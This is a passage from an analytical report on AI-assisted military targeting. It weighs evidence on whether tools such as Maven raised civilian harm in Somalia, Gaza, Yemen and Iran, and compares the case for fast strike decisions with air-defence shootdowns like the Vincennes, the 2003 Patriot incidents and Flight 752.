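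The mission's choice of crime is also open to debate. Under Additional Protocol I, indiscriminate attacks include those not directed at a specific military objective. The missiles that hit the school were precise, and the mission found that the Americans had aimed at the building. The crime of deliberately attacking civilian objects might seem to fit better, but prosecutors would then have to show that those responsible knew the building was civilian. Supporters of the mission's choice could argue that an attacker who fires without properly establishing what a building is has not directed the attack at a military objective, however accurate the missile. An American defence lawyer would probably answer that the officers aimed at a specific military objective but were wrong about where it was.

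The duty to take feasible precautions is the stronger basis for criticism, because it does not require anyone to have known about the children. Anyone who looked could have found the school's website and the satellite images. The officers who set the coordinates may have had no practical way to see the 2019 note, so it would be unfair to blame them personally for missing it. But the note was in the American government's records, and the people who ran the two databases had years to connect them. The state could therefore be responsible for a failure of precautions even if every officer involved on the day acted in good faith.

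In November, the legal scholars Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examined whether the available evidence shows a violation in the first part of *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, and considered American accountability in the second. The accountability of individual commanders may depend largely on the warnings that CNN described. An officer who overrode a warning about this particular building would find it much harder to claim an honest mistake than one who never saw any sign that the entry was old.

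## Whether civilian harm rose when AI sped up air campaigns

The school in Minab was one of more than 13,000 places that American forces struck in the first 38 days of the Iran war. A single case can't show whether civilians die more often when targeting speeds up. Figures for whole campaigns are better evidence, but armed forces rarely disclose which strikes used AI. In Somalia, monitors counted about three times as many civilian deaths from American strikes in the two years after Maven arrived as in the two years before. Most of that rise came from an increase in strikes, and the US government had loosened its rules for attacks there a few months before Maven arrived.

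### Strikes, harmful strikes and deaths

Civilian deaths in a campaign are the product of three figures:

civilian deaths = strikes × share of strikes that harm civilians × deaths per harmful strike

Suppose an air force makes 100 strikes, and one in ten harms civilians, killing three on average, so 30 civilians die. AI then helps it make 300 strikes, while better checks cut the harmful share to one in 20. Now 15 strikes harm civilians and 45 die, so the death toll rises by half even though the average strike is half as dangerous. To keep the toll at 30, the air force would have had to make the average strike two-thirds less dangerous.

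The formula uses the total number of strikes in the campaign, not the number per day. A headquarters that works through a fixed list of targets in 40 days instead of 120 triples its pace, but the total stays the same. Speed adds strikes only if the force attacks targets it would otherwise have missed or left alone.

One such attack came in October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance covered his compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a farm labourer on his way home with two friends, lost his right arm, and both friends died. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) draws this account from Katrina Manson's book on Maven and from Barakat's interview with the American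 broadcaster NPR. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The Intercept published Shabibi's article in November 2026 with Airwars, which has records of reported American strikes in Somalia going back to 2007. Manson had found that Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase for US special forces in Somalia, in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before that month with the two years after it. The table gives the results as Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises them. The last two rows are calculated from the others by division.

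| Somalia | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Share that killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Deaths per harmful strike | About 2.7 | About 2.5 | Little change |

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes, and about 19 from the increase in deaths per strike. Deaths per strike rose because a larger share of strikes harmed civilians. The strikes that did harm civilians killed about as many people on average as before.

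The number of strikes clearly grew, but the apparent growth in danger to civilians could be due to chance. About nine strikes harmed civilians in the earlier period and just over 30 in the later one. With so few cases, a gap this wide would appear about one time in four even if the underlying danger had not changed.

A single disputed report could also account for much of the difference. Airwars lists a claim from May 2019 that a strike killed 13 civilians, and grades it "weak" because it has only one source. If the total of 79 includes that claim, dropping it would shrink the rise in deaths per strike from 32 per cent to 11 per cent. The total probably includes claims of this kind, because Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 deaths with stronger evidence since 2007, while the study's two periods alone add up to 104.

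Official figures would show almost no civilian deaths in either period. In early 2020, US Africa Command still said that more than a decade of attacks had caused two civilian casualties, a woman and a child hit in April 2018, according to The Intercept (2020). Its internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019, with at least 18 civilians killed or wounded. For all of 2019, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism recorded 63 strikes and between zero and 29 civilian deaths. The Bureau also gathered much of the earlier information that Airwars uses, so different people were counting by the end of the later period. If researchers looked harder after 2018, they would have found more strikes that harmed civilians even if the number of such strikes had not changed.

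### The rules changed as well

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Shabibi reports that the administration relaxed this standard, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and used more private contractors.

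Looser rules would raise both of the figures that went up. Commanders who need less certainty can approve more strikes, including some that the old standard would have stopped because civilians were nearby. Critics expect much the same pattern from AI, so the Somali totals can't separate the two causes. The dates don't help either, because the new rules already applied during the last nine months of the "before" period.

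Later strike counts in Somalia suggest that policy affects the number of strikes more than software does. The United States carried out about 76 strikes a year there in the two years after Maven arrived. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts only 48 during Joe Biden's four years as president, or 12 a year. Under Trump's second administration, there were at least 207 by July 2026. The Pentagon had Maven throughout, but the number of strikes changed with the president.

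Shabibi acknowledges these other causes and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The article's firmest claim is that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this but don't show that Maven made any given strike more dangerous.

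Civilian harm may have risen when AI sped up air campaigns. Manson writes that the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. But their developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so they may have done better there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. A military that tries out new software where mistakes have the fewest consequences for it may also be less careful there in other ways.

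### Gaza

On 10 November 2023, the Israeli army put its total at 15,000 targets. By then, Gaza's health ministry had counted about 11,000 dead, including some 4,500 children. The ministry does not separate civilians from fighters, and its total includes people who died in ground fighting and shelling. Even so, the count includes about 30 children for every 100 targets.

Officers have said that Lavender and the Gospel helped produce these targets, but nobody has published how many of the deaths came from strikes that either system proposed. The pressure for more targets and the fixed allowance for civilian deaths would have raised the toll however the targets were found.

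### Yemen in 2025

From March to May 2025 the United States bombed the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 45 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Has Struck Over 1,000 Houthi Targets in Renewed Campaign*. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the campaign killed at least 224 civilians in at least 30 incidents, nearly as many as American strikes had killed in Yemen over the previous 20 years. The Yemen Data Project, another monitor, counted at least 238 deaths, including 24 children, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Admits To Committing Major Civilian Massacres in Yemen Last Year* (2026).

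The Pentagon concluded in its own review that three attacks had "more likely than not" harmed civilians, and accepted that they had killed 153 people and injured 243 (Finley, 2026, *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year*, AP). An attack on the port of Ras Isa killed 80 people, and one on a detention centre killed 68.

On Airwars' figures, civilian deaths in Yemen were distributed differently from those in Somalia. About two-thirds of the Yemeni deaths resulted from two decisions, to strike the port and the detention centre. Only about 3 per cent of strikes in Yemen harmed civilians, but those that did killed more than seven people on average. Excluding the port and the detention centre, that average drops to between two and three, close to the Somali figure.

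Neither appears to have involved a fleeting target. Ras Isa is a port, a fixed target, and most of the people killed there worked at it. Central Command said at the time that it had meant to destroy a source of fuel and revenue. No public evidence suggests that anyone had only minutes to approve the attack. AI's role in the campaign is unknown. American forces had used Maven to find rocket launchers in Yemen by 2024, so they may well have used it again, but the U.S. Department of Defense deliberately limited what it disclosed about the 2025 operation.

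### Iran in 2026

AI's role is clearest in Iran, at least for the campaign as a whole. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials said Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons for them. The pace was also the fastest on record. WDEF's *US-Israel conducted more strikes per day in Iran*, citing an Airwars analysis, reports that the United States and Israel claimed to have hit about 4,000 targets in the first four days, more than the coalition against Islamic State hit in its first six months. Their daily average was nearly double Israel's in the first four days of the Gaza war. By the fourth week, the American rate had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*.

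Vision of Humanity reports that the Human Rights Activists News Agency, a US-based monitor, had counted more than 1,700 civilian deaths by April, about 15 per cent of them children. That total covers both American and Israeli attacks, so the death rate must be calculated using both countries' targets. Israel hit about 4,000 targets, according to The Jerusalem Post, which brings the combined number to about 17,000 and the rate to roughly ten deaths per 100 targets. About one in eleven of the deaths occurred at the Minab school.

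The size of a "target" varies. The Jerusalem Post reports that one target may be an entire base, and that Israel's 4,000 targets took around 10,800 separate attacks. Counting those attacks instead of targets would lower the combined rate to about seven deaths per 100. The death toll is also uncertain, and it has since grown. In September, Iran's health minister reported that one night of American strikes had killed 18 people. According to the Iranian Red Crescent, four of them died at a wedding (AlaaElDin and Singh, 2026, *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll*).

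Common Dreams' *Vance Says US 'Never Targets Civilians'* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of American attacks in the first 40 days hurt civilians or damaged civilian infrastructure. This figure isn't comparable with the one in five in Somalia because it includes attacks that damaged buildings but hurt nobody. It also probably describes a smaller set of attacks that drew attention, since nobody outside the military has documented all 13,000 American targets one by one.

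| Campaign | Strikes or targets | Civilian deaths | Deaths per 100 | Is AI's part known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, two years before Maven | 64 strikes | At least 25 (Airwars) | 39 | Maven had not yet arrived |
| Somalia, two years after | 153 strikes | At least 79 (Airwars) | 52 | Maven was in the country, but its use in each strike is secret |
| Gaza, first 35 days | 15,000 targets | About 11,000 dead, including fighters (health ministry) | 73, including fighters | From officers' testimony, not for each strike |
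| Yemen, 2025 | Over 1,000 targets | 153 (Pentagon) to 238 (Yemen Data Project) | 15 to 24 | No |
| Iran, to April 2026 | About 17,000 targets | Over 1,700 (Human Rights Activists News Agency) | 10 | For the American campaign as a whole, not for each strike |

### Has AI made each strike safer?

Targets, rules and counting differ too much between wars for a comparison of death rates to show what the software did. Someone defending Maven could cite the campaign in the last row, which relied on it most openly and had the lowest death rate per target. But many Iranian targets were military sites that planners had studied for years, whereas strikes in Somalia were often aimed at individuals or small groups. A critic could use the same method to cite Gaza, where the army also relied heavily on AI and the rate was far higher.

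The Iranian figures show how much the number of strikes matters. Iran had about 17 times as many targets as Yemen and, using Airwars' count for Yemen, fewer than half as many deaths per target. Total deaths were still more than seven times as high in Iran.

There is no direct evidence that AI lowered the harm per strike. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is "critical" to protecting civilians in war, but its quoted reply included no casualty figures. CSIS's favourable judgement of Maven isn't based on casualty data either. The software could still have prevented deaths if no-strike searches stopped some strikes. Those strikes would have left no casualties to count, and the military has not published how many were stopped this way.

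### What a real test would need

The US military itself may not currently be able to tell whether civilian harm rose when AI sped up its air campaigns. In February 2024 American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven's algorithms had helped to find them. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When reporters asked about AI, a spokesperson first replied that there was no indication anyone had used it, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described.

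That gap looks fixable. The US agency that runs Maven's image recognition already puts a standard label on intelligence products made by AI, so staff could copy the label into each strike's file. The file would also have to record which step the software performed, since translating an intercepted message is very different from nominating a person to be killed.

To test the argument about time, researchers would also need to know when the target first entered the system, when the proposal reached the approver, when the approver answered and when the weapon left the aircraft. Without these timestamps, they could find that AI-assisted strikes were more dangerous and still not know whether haste, bad data or a loose casualty limit was to blame. The records should include rejected proposals, because a system that produces many bad candidates may do little harm if approvers reliably turn them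 down.

Researchers could compare strikes with and without AI on similar targets, in similar surroundings and under the same rules. Ideally, they would study headquarters that adopted the software at different times, so that a change of president or policy would affect those with and without it at once. Independent investigators would have to examine civilian harm with equal effort in both groups, and also review the civilian casualty forecasts that staff made before the strikes.

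A study would need many more strikes than there were in Somalia. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from one harmful strike in seven to one in five, it would need about 680 strikes in each group. It would need more where harm was rarer, as in Yemen. The Iran campaign was more than large enough for such a study, provided that staff handled some targets without AI.

Secrecy is an obstacle, but the Pentagon could give outside analysts the kind of access to classified records that Lewis had for Afghanistan, or release the files after a delay with exact locations removed. Instead, it has recently disclosed less. Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia between January and the end of November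 2026.

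## The case for fast decisions and the cost of waiting

Counts of civilians killed by air strikes leave out people who die because a strike came too late. If a rocket launcher escapes and fires on a town the next day, its victims are counted as killed by the enemy. Defenders of faster targeting want these deaths weighed alongside those caused by strikes, because a commander who holds fire accepts a risk on other people's behalf.

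### What speed is supposed to achieve

Some targets are exposed only briefly, like the Iraqi missile launchers that fired and drove away in 1991. David Deptula, the principal attack planner for that year's air campaign, told Schogol that what matters most is whether AI supports the kill chain or controls it. In his view, commanders and operators must keep appropriate human judgement over the use of force. That standard leaves open how much time judgement needs, because an officer formally makes the decision whether given 20 seconds or 20 minutes.

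Deptula has also argued for a kind of speed that doesn't require anyone to approve strikes sooner. In *Speed Is Life*, Deptula and Penney (2021) call for the US Air Force to update its aircraft systems and networks faster, so that they keep working under attack. They blame some of the delay on funding rules designed for hardware.

Soldiers under fire have a more direct claim to a quick decision. Some American troops in Afghanistan complained that the 2009 restrictions delayed their air support. Casualties across the force did not appear to rise, but individual patrols could still have suffered because of the delays. Lewis found that troops acting in self-defence often mistook civilians for fighters, so the most urgent requests can be among the least reliable.

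Another argument is that the enemy may decide faster. Ross Coffman, a retired general and former deputy head of US Army Futures Command, told Schogol that America's adversaries are developing weapons that detect movement and fire automatically. Soldiers who stop to ask permission could lose every exchange with such a weapon. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the Pentagon's National Defense University, proposes treating "decision-space" as a domain of war. It calls for authority to shift between people and machines as conditions change.

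Some supporters of tighter rules accept part of the case for speed. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, but accepts that autonomy has real value for the speed of command decisions and in places where forces cannot communicate. For example, a drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive an operator's decision.

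These arguments are strongest when two forces are shooting at each other. An enemy gun that fires automatically is a reason to shoot back quickly, but not to spend less time checking a warehouse 200 kilometres away. A mobile headquarters is a less clear case. If its staff can plan and move within an hour, a missile launched after a two-hour review may hit an empty building.

Speed might also save lives by shortening a war. Nadibaidze and colleagues list faster and larger-scale decision-making among the possible strategic and humanitarian benefits of decision support. If a war kills 50 civilians a day, ending it 30 days earlier would save 1,500 people, which could outweigh several hundred extra deaths from hastier strikes. But the war ends earlier only if the enemy gives up sooner, and losing targets faster may not persuade it to. American strikes were still killing people in Iran in September,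 months after the fast opening campaign.

The remaining claims concern the staff's workload. Joseph Votel, the former head of Central Command, favours using AI to help select targets because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people. A speaker quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) makes a similar case for platforms such as Maven, describing targeting as "a very bureaucratic, large-scale doctrinal process" that AI makes manageable. Fatigue was one of the causes of the Kunduz attack, and software that sorts video overnight could leave analysts less tired when they reach a doubtful case. The software could also search more of a target's surroundings for civilians than staff could by hand.

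Critics of haste can accept these benefits because none of them requires approving a strike in less time. But the benefits depend on headquarters letting analysts keep some of the time they save, and commanders in Gaza seem mostly to have asked for more targets instead.

### "Speed wins"

The best-known official statement on speed comes from an AI strategy that the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, issued on 9 January. Its phrase "speed wins" refers to how fast the armed forces adopt AI, but readers could take it for a policy on strikes when Jones and Kinsella quote it in their article on kill chains. In the strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the armed forces to measure how quickly they field and update systems, and to have the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release.

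Hegseth also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system does what people intend, so he is comparing the risk of adopting AI too late with the risk of using flawed software. The strategy sets no time limit for approving a strike.

Hegseth's plans could still affect how well people review strikes. He wants officials to remove obstacles to rapid fielding in areas such as testing and certification, and creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. One of seven leading projects will develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

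Fielding a good no-strike search a year earlier could save lives, so delay is not always safer. But when models change often, staff have less time to learn where each one fails. The soldiers who developed Maven learned about its failures when the weather changed. Hegseth orders regular reports on the speed of deployment, the use of AI and its effect on missions. The unclassified text of his order does not require figures on mistaken identifications or harm to civilians, so commanders could meet its goals with a system that makes more mistakes.

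### A rule for waiting

The arguments on both sides fit into one rule. A commander should hold fire while the expected harm avoided by better identification exceeds the expected harm if the target escapes or strikes first. In symbols, wait if:

p × d × C > (1 − p) × q × L

On the left, p is the chance that the target is not what it seems, d is the chance that waiting would expose the mistake, and C is the number of civilians a mistaken strike would kill. On the right, q is the chance that a real target escapes or strikes first during the wait, and L is the number of people who would die as a result.

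The table applies the rule to invented numbers. The launcher has a 60 per cent chance of firing within ten minutes, or about 3 per cent in any 20 seconds.

| Target and length of wait | Expected deaths avoided | Expected deaths from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launcher, 20 seconds | 0.10 × 0.20 × 4 = 0.08 | 0.90 × 0.03 × 2 = 0.05 | Wait |
| Rocket launcher, ten minutes | 0.10 × 0.50 × 4 = 0.20 | 0.90 × 0.60 × 2 = 1.08 | Do not wait that long |
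| Commander at home, one day | 0.10 × 0.50 × 6 = 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.20 × 1 = 0.18 | Wait |
| Fixed depot, one hour | 0.02 × 0.80 × 50 = 0.80 | 0.98 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 | Wait |

It is worth taking 20 seconds for a last look at the launcher, but watching it for ten minutes would probably cause more deaths than it prevented. The decision to wait is easiest for the depot, because it will almost certainly still be there in an hour. There is only a 2 per cent chance that it is no longer a depot, but a mistaken strike would kill 50 people.

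For the commander, the answer depends on how dangerous he is. The rule favours striking at once if losing track of him for a while would lead to more than about 1.7 deaths instead of one. However, the calculation covers only the chance that he is the wrong man. Suppose he is the right man, five relatives live with him, and there is a 30 per cent chance of catching him alone on the road during the day. Waiting then avoids another 1.35 expected deaths, and an immediate strike is justified only if losing him would lead to more than nine deaths.

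The rule depends on accurate estimates, and d is easy to overestimate. In Kabul, following the car for eight hours did not expose the mistake. Commanders may also find it easier to imagine the soldiers a launcher could kill than a family they haven't noticed. The rule also does not replace the law, which forbids some attacks even when the calculation supports them.

### When the threat sets the clock

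The case for speed is strongest in air defence, because a crew that waits too long to respond to an incoming missile may be killed. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. US Navy commanders there then received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to be shot at before responding.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), seven minutes and five seconds passed from when the ship first detected the airliner to when the captain decided to fire. Captain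 Will Rogers heard of a possible threat about four minutes before he made that decision. General George Crist, then head of Central Command, estimated that Rogers actually had less than a minute to decide.

Early on, an operator picked up a military identification code and announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. The Airbus was not sending that code. The operator had left the equipment trained on the airfield, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Another sailor checked the flight timetable and found no match. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes the missed match partly to the dark room, a change of time zone and the flight's late departure.

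Then a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship. The ship's combat system, Aegis, had correctly recorded that it was climbing. The officer advising Rogers passed on the reports without checking the screen in front of him, which would have shown the mistake immediately. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who expect an attack reject information that doesn't fit it.

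Rogers had permission to shoot at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was about nine miles away, which gained him roughly two minutes. In that time he received the false reports that it was descending. Crist thought the last of these reports might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that it was decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still flying straight at the ship and ignoring warnings. Both concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he had.

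### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, did very well against its intended targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. None of the nine caused damage or deaths. This is probably the best evidence that fast, heavily automated decisions can save lives.

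Patriot crews also shot down two friendly aircraft. On the night of 22 March, one battery mistook a British Tornado returning to Kuwait for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and shot it down, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) says the crew had about a minute to decide. The criteria their computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification system had failed, probably without warning its crew. The battery was missing one set of identification codes, and its main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States.

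The British inquiry concluded that if the battery had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Even a short wait, then, would probably have exposed the mistake. Iraq's known weapons also made a false alarm more likely than the computer's general criteria implied. The crew knew neither fact and had trained to fire early.

In the other shooting, a battery mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot crews shot down an aircraft on roughly one sortie in 20,000. But there were only nine real missiles to engage, so those two mistakes made up 18 per cent of the 11 American engagements. Many of the shots can therefore be mistakes even when the rate of false alarms is very low.

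*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the shootings to decades of design and training. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training never covered this. Crews learned routines by rote in a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Hawley, an army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the 1970s, wrote for CNAS (2017), a Washington research institute, that the human side of automation is often the hardest part to get right.

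### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq about four hours earlier and was expecting a counterattack. An Iranian general said the operator had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile and had "10 seconds to decide".

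According to the timeline in the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), the operator classified the aircraft as a threat at 6:13:56. By Iran's account, he tried to contact his superiors 23 seconds later, but the message did not get through. He fired 20 seconds after that, 43 seconds after classifying the aircraft as a threat. Another missile followed half a minute later.

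A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour would have crossed the unit's range of 12 to 16 kilometres in about a minute, so the operator had reason to hurry. But the main mistakes had been made earlier. His equipment was probably misaligned from north by 105 degrees, which made an aircraft leaving the airport look like one arriving from the direction of Iraq. Iran says the error arose when the unit moved 100 metres at 4.54 a.m., 80 minutes before the launch. The Canadian investigators doubted that such a short move would cause the error, and thought commanders should have noticed it in the hours the unit was in place.

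The misalignment would not have hidden that the airliner was climbing, although the investigators did not know how precisely the equipment displayed altitude. Iran also said the operator fired without the required approval, and the Canadians found nothing to contradict this. They put more blame on the senior officials who had placed missile units on high alert beside an international airport and left the airspace open. Nine other airliners had taken off from the airport that night. Closing the airspace would have protected passengers no matter how little time the operator had.

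### Would more automation have helped?

On the Vincennes, Aegis had the right altitude and the crew misread it. Crowe recommended that the ship's large displays show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, simple automation that might have exposed the false reports. Automatic firing could have been worse, because standing instructions required ships in the Gulf to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". A program that acted on this label at 20 miles would have shot down the airliner about two minutes sooner.

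The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a computer that was wrong, so taking the crew out of the decision would not have saved the aircraft. The Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery could have little idea of what other radars were tracking, and better links between radars might have prevented the loss. In Tehran, a data link to civilian air traffic control could have labelled the Ukrainian aircraft as an airliner before the operator had to judge it. Iran says its military had already cleared the flight for take-off, but it's not known whether anyone told the missile unit.

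Automation would probably have helped in all three cases if it had given the crew correct information or made an error obvious, but it would have been dangerous if it had fired on a wrong classification. Hawley and the Defense Science Board both recommended giving Patriot operators more control.

In a mass attack, a crew may not have time to assess every missile. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and the crew needs ten seconds for each, it can consider only six. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic design, but objected that Iraq had presented the opposite problem, a few missiles among thousands of friendly flights. A crew could therefore switch to automatic fire when many missiles are coming and commanders have cleared the sky of other aircraft. Commanders would need to plan this in advance because they could not clear the airspace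 over a capital in 43 seconds.

### Where the urgency comes from

The need for speed in air defence doesn't carry over to most of a planned bombing campaign. Bases and depots don't move, and a mobile launcher elsewhere on the target list doesn't justify rushing the check of a building in Minab.

This reply has limits because many strikes are dynamic. Even in a campaign that starts with fixed targets, the share of targets that can move is likely to grow as forces work through the original list.

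Critics also argue that fast campaigns create some of the urgency that their defenders cite. In the depot example, there was a 1 per cent chance before the war that the enemy would empty the depot within an hour. If the first explosions raise that chance to 30 per cent, the expected deaths from waiting an hour rise from 0.05 to 1.47. That is more than the 0.80 deaths the check would prevent, so the rule now favours firing at once. The attacker could have made the check a day earlier with little risk. Because the waiting rule treats the deadline as fixed, it can justify a rushed strike without showing that the rush was necessary.

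Commanders can feel this pressure even when the enemy does nothing. Noah Sylvia of RUSI told The National in *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster tempo left them "facing a greater pressure to create targets more quickly". If two armies each speed up in response to the other, both may end up with less time and no advantage. In air defence too, a state's own choices can reduce the time it has to decide. Iran's missile crews were on high alert because Iran had just fired on American forces, in retaliation for the US killing of General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Crowe noted that the Vincennes lost much of the warning time its radar was built to provide because it was operating close to an airfield on land.

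But an officer facing a deadline still has to meet it, even if it was avoidable. If planners failed to check the depot last week, the officer on duty cannot recover that time, and refusing to fire may let the weapons reach the front. Slowing down also works poorly when only one side does it and the other is attacking. The people beneath the nine Iraqi missiles had not chosen the pace, and a longer review of each missile would have put them in greater danger.

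## Rules and designs that keep time for judgement

A military can protect time for deliberation by limiting how many targets each reviewer handles, slowing reviews that don't need to be fast, or making better use of the time available. Most of these measures take extra working hours. How much they slow a campaign depends on the number of reviewers and on whether the work happens before the first strike.

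Suppose 20 reviewers must clear 1,000 targets, about as many as American forces struck on the first day in Iran. Of these, 900 are fixed, including 200 close to homes, and 100 can move. The table shows how long the list would take with each remedy alone, assuming a normal review takes ten minutes.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Time to clear the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 8 hours 20 minutes |
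| Cap of six reviews an hour for each reviewer | More targets squeezing each review | No change |
| At least 20 minutes for each fixed target | Haste that the target does not require | 15 hours 50 minutes |
| 30 minutes for targets near homes, five for the rest | Equal time for unequal risks | No change |
| Second reviewer for targets near homes | One person's oversight | 10 hours |
| Reviewer judges before seeing the machine's answer, taking a third longer | Automation bias | About 11 hours |
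| One-hour recheck of 200 entries that have expired | Old data | 18 hours 20 minutes |

Each of these would fit within a day, and using 40 reviewers would halve every figure. Some of the lost speed may also have little value. Steven Feldstein, the former US official, told O'Connor that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the Iran war has not proved them right.

### Caps, minimum times and sorting

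A cap on how many reviews each person does per hour stops a headquarters from using all the time that software saves to add more targets. Commanders who want a faster pace need more reviewers. At six reviews per person per hour, the US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would need 167 reviewers on duty.

American medicine has capped reviewers' daily workload for decades. Under federal rules that followed a 1988 law on laboratories, one person may examine at most 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work. The rules also forbid laboratories to treat the maximum as a performance target. An army that set a cap would need the same ban, since officers in Gaza said their superiors judged them by output.

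An hourly cap on names doesn't ensure that an officer spends longer on each one, as Gaza also shows. If the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name handled 50 names in an eight-hour shift, he averaged just over six an hour, so a cap of seven would not have changed his practice.

A minimum review time deals with that problem more directly. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defensive systems that have to fire at once. The group cites research suggesting that people need about three seconds to grasp a situation and gain little from more than seven. Some of that research measured how long drivers in automated cars need to understand the traffic around them. A strike reviewer may need longer than a driver,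 who can see the road, because the reviewer might have to open an old image or phone someone.

A five-second minimum would prevent only the most reflexive approvals. The check in Gaza took 20 seconds, and the Iranian operator who shot down the Ukrainian airliner fired 43 seconds after classifying it as a threat. The group calls five seconds a bare minimum and says operators also need training, clear displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

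For fixed targets the minimum review time could be far longer, because a delay matters little when the target will still be there in an hour. A minimum is hard to enforce, though, because a reviewer can let 20 minutes pass without opening the file, and a commander in a hurry can label a warehouse urgent. Somebody would have to record and count the exceptions.

The second Patriot shooting in 2003 shows that a built-in pause does not protect people if those who end it do not know that they are doing so. After the loss of the Tornado, the US Army kept Patriot launchers on standby, so that crews would have to take a deliberate step before firing. An officer then ordered the launchers to "ready" as a preparation. The change made the system fire automatically, and it killed an American pilot. The officer either did not know this would happen or had forgotten.

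Sorting targets by who lives nearby adds no time in the table because the extra time for reviewing targets near homes is taken from the reviews of remote ones. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares two US Senate bills that contain related ideas, though the bills sort AI outputs and systems rather than targets. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for extra review. The bill from Chris Coons and Jack Reed would classify AI capabilities by how much human judgement they need to reduce risks to life.

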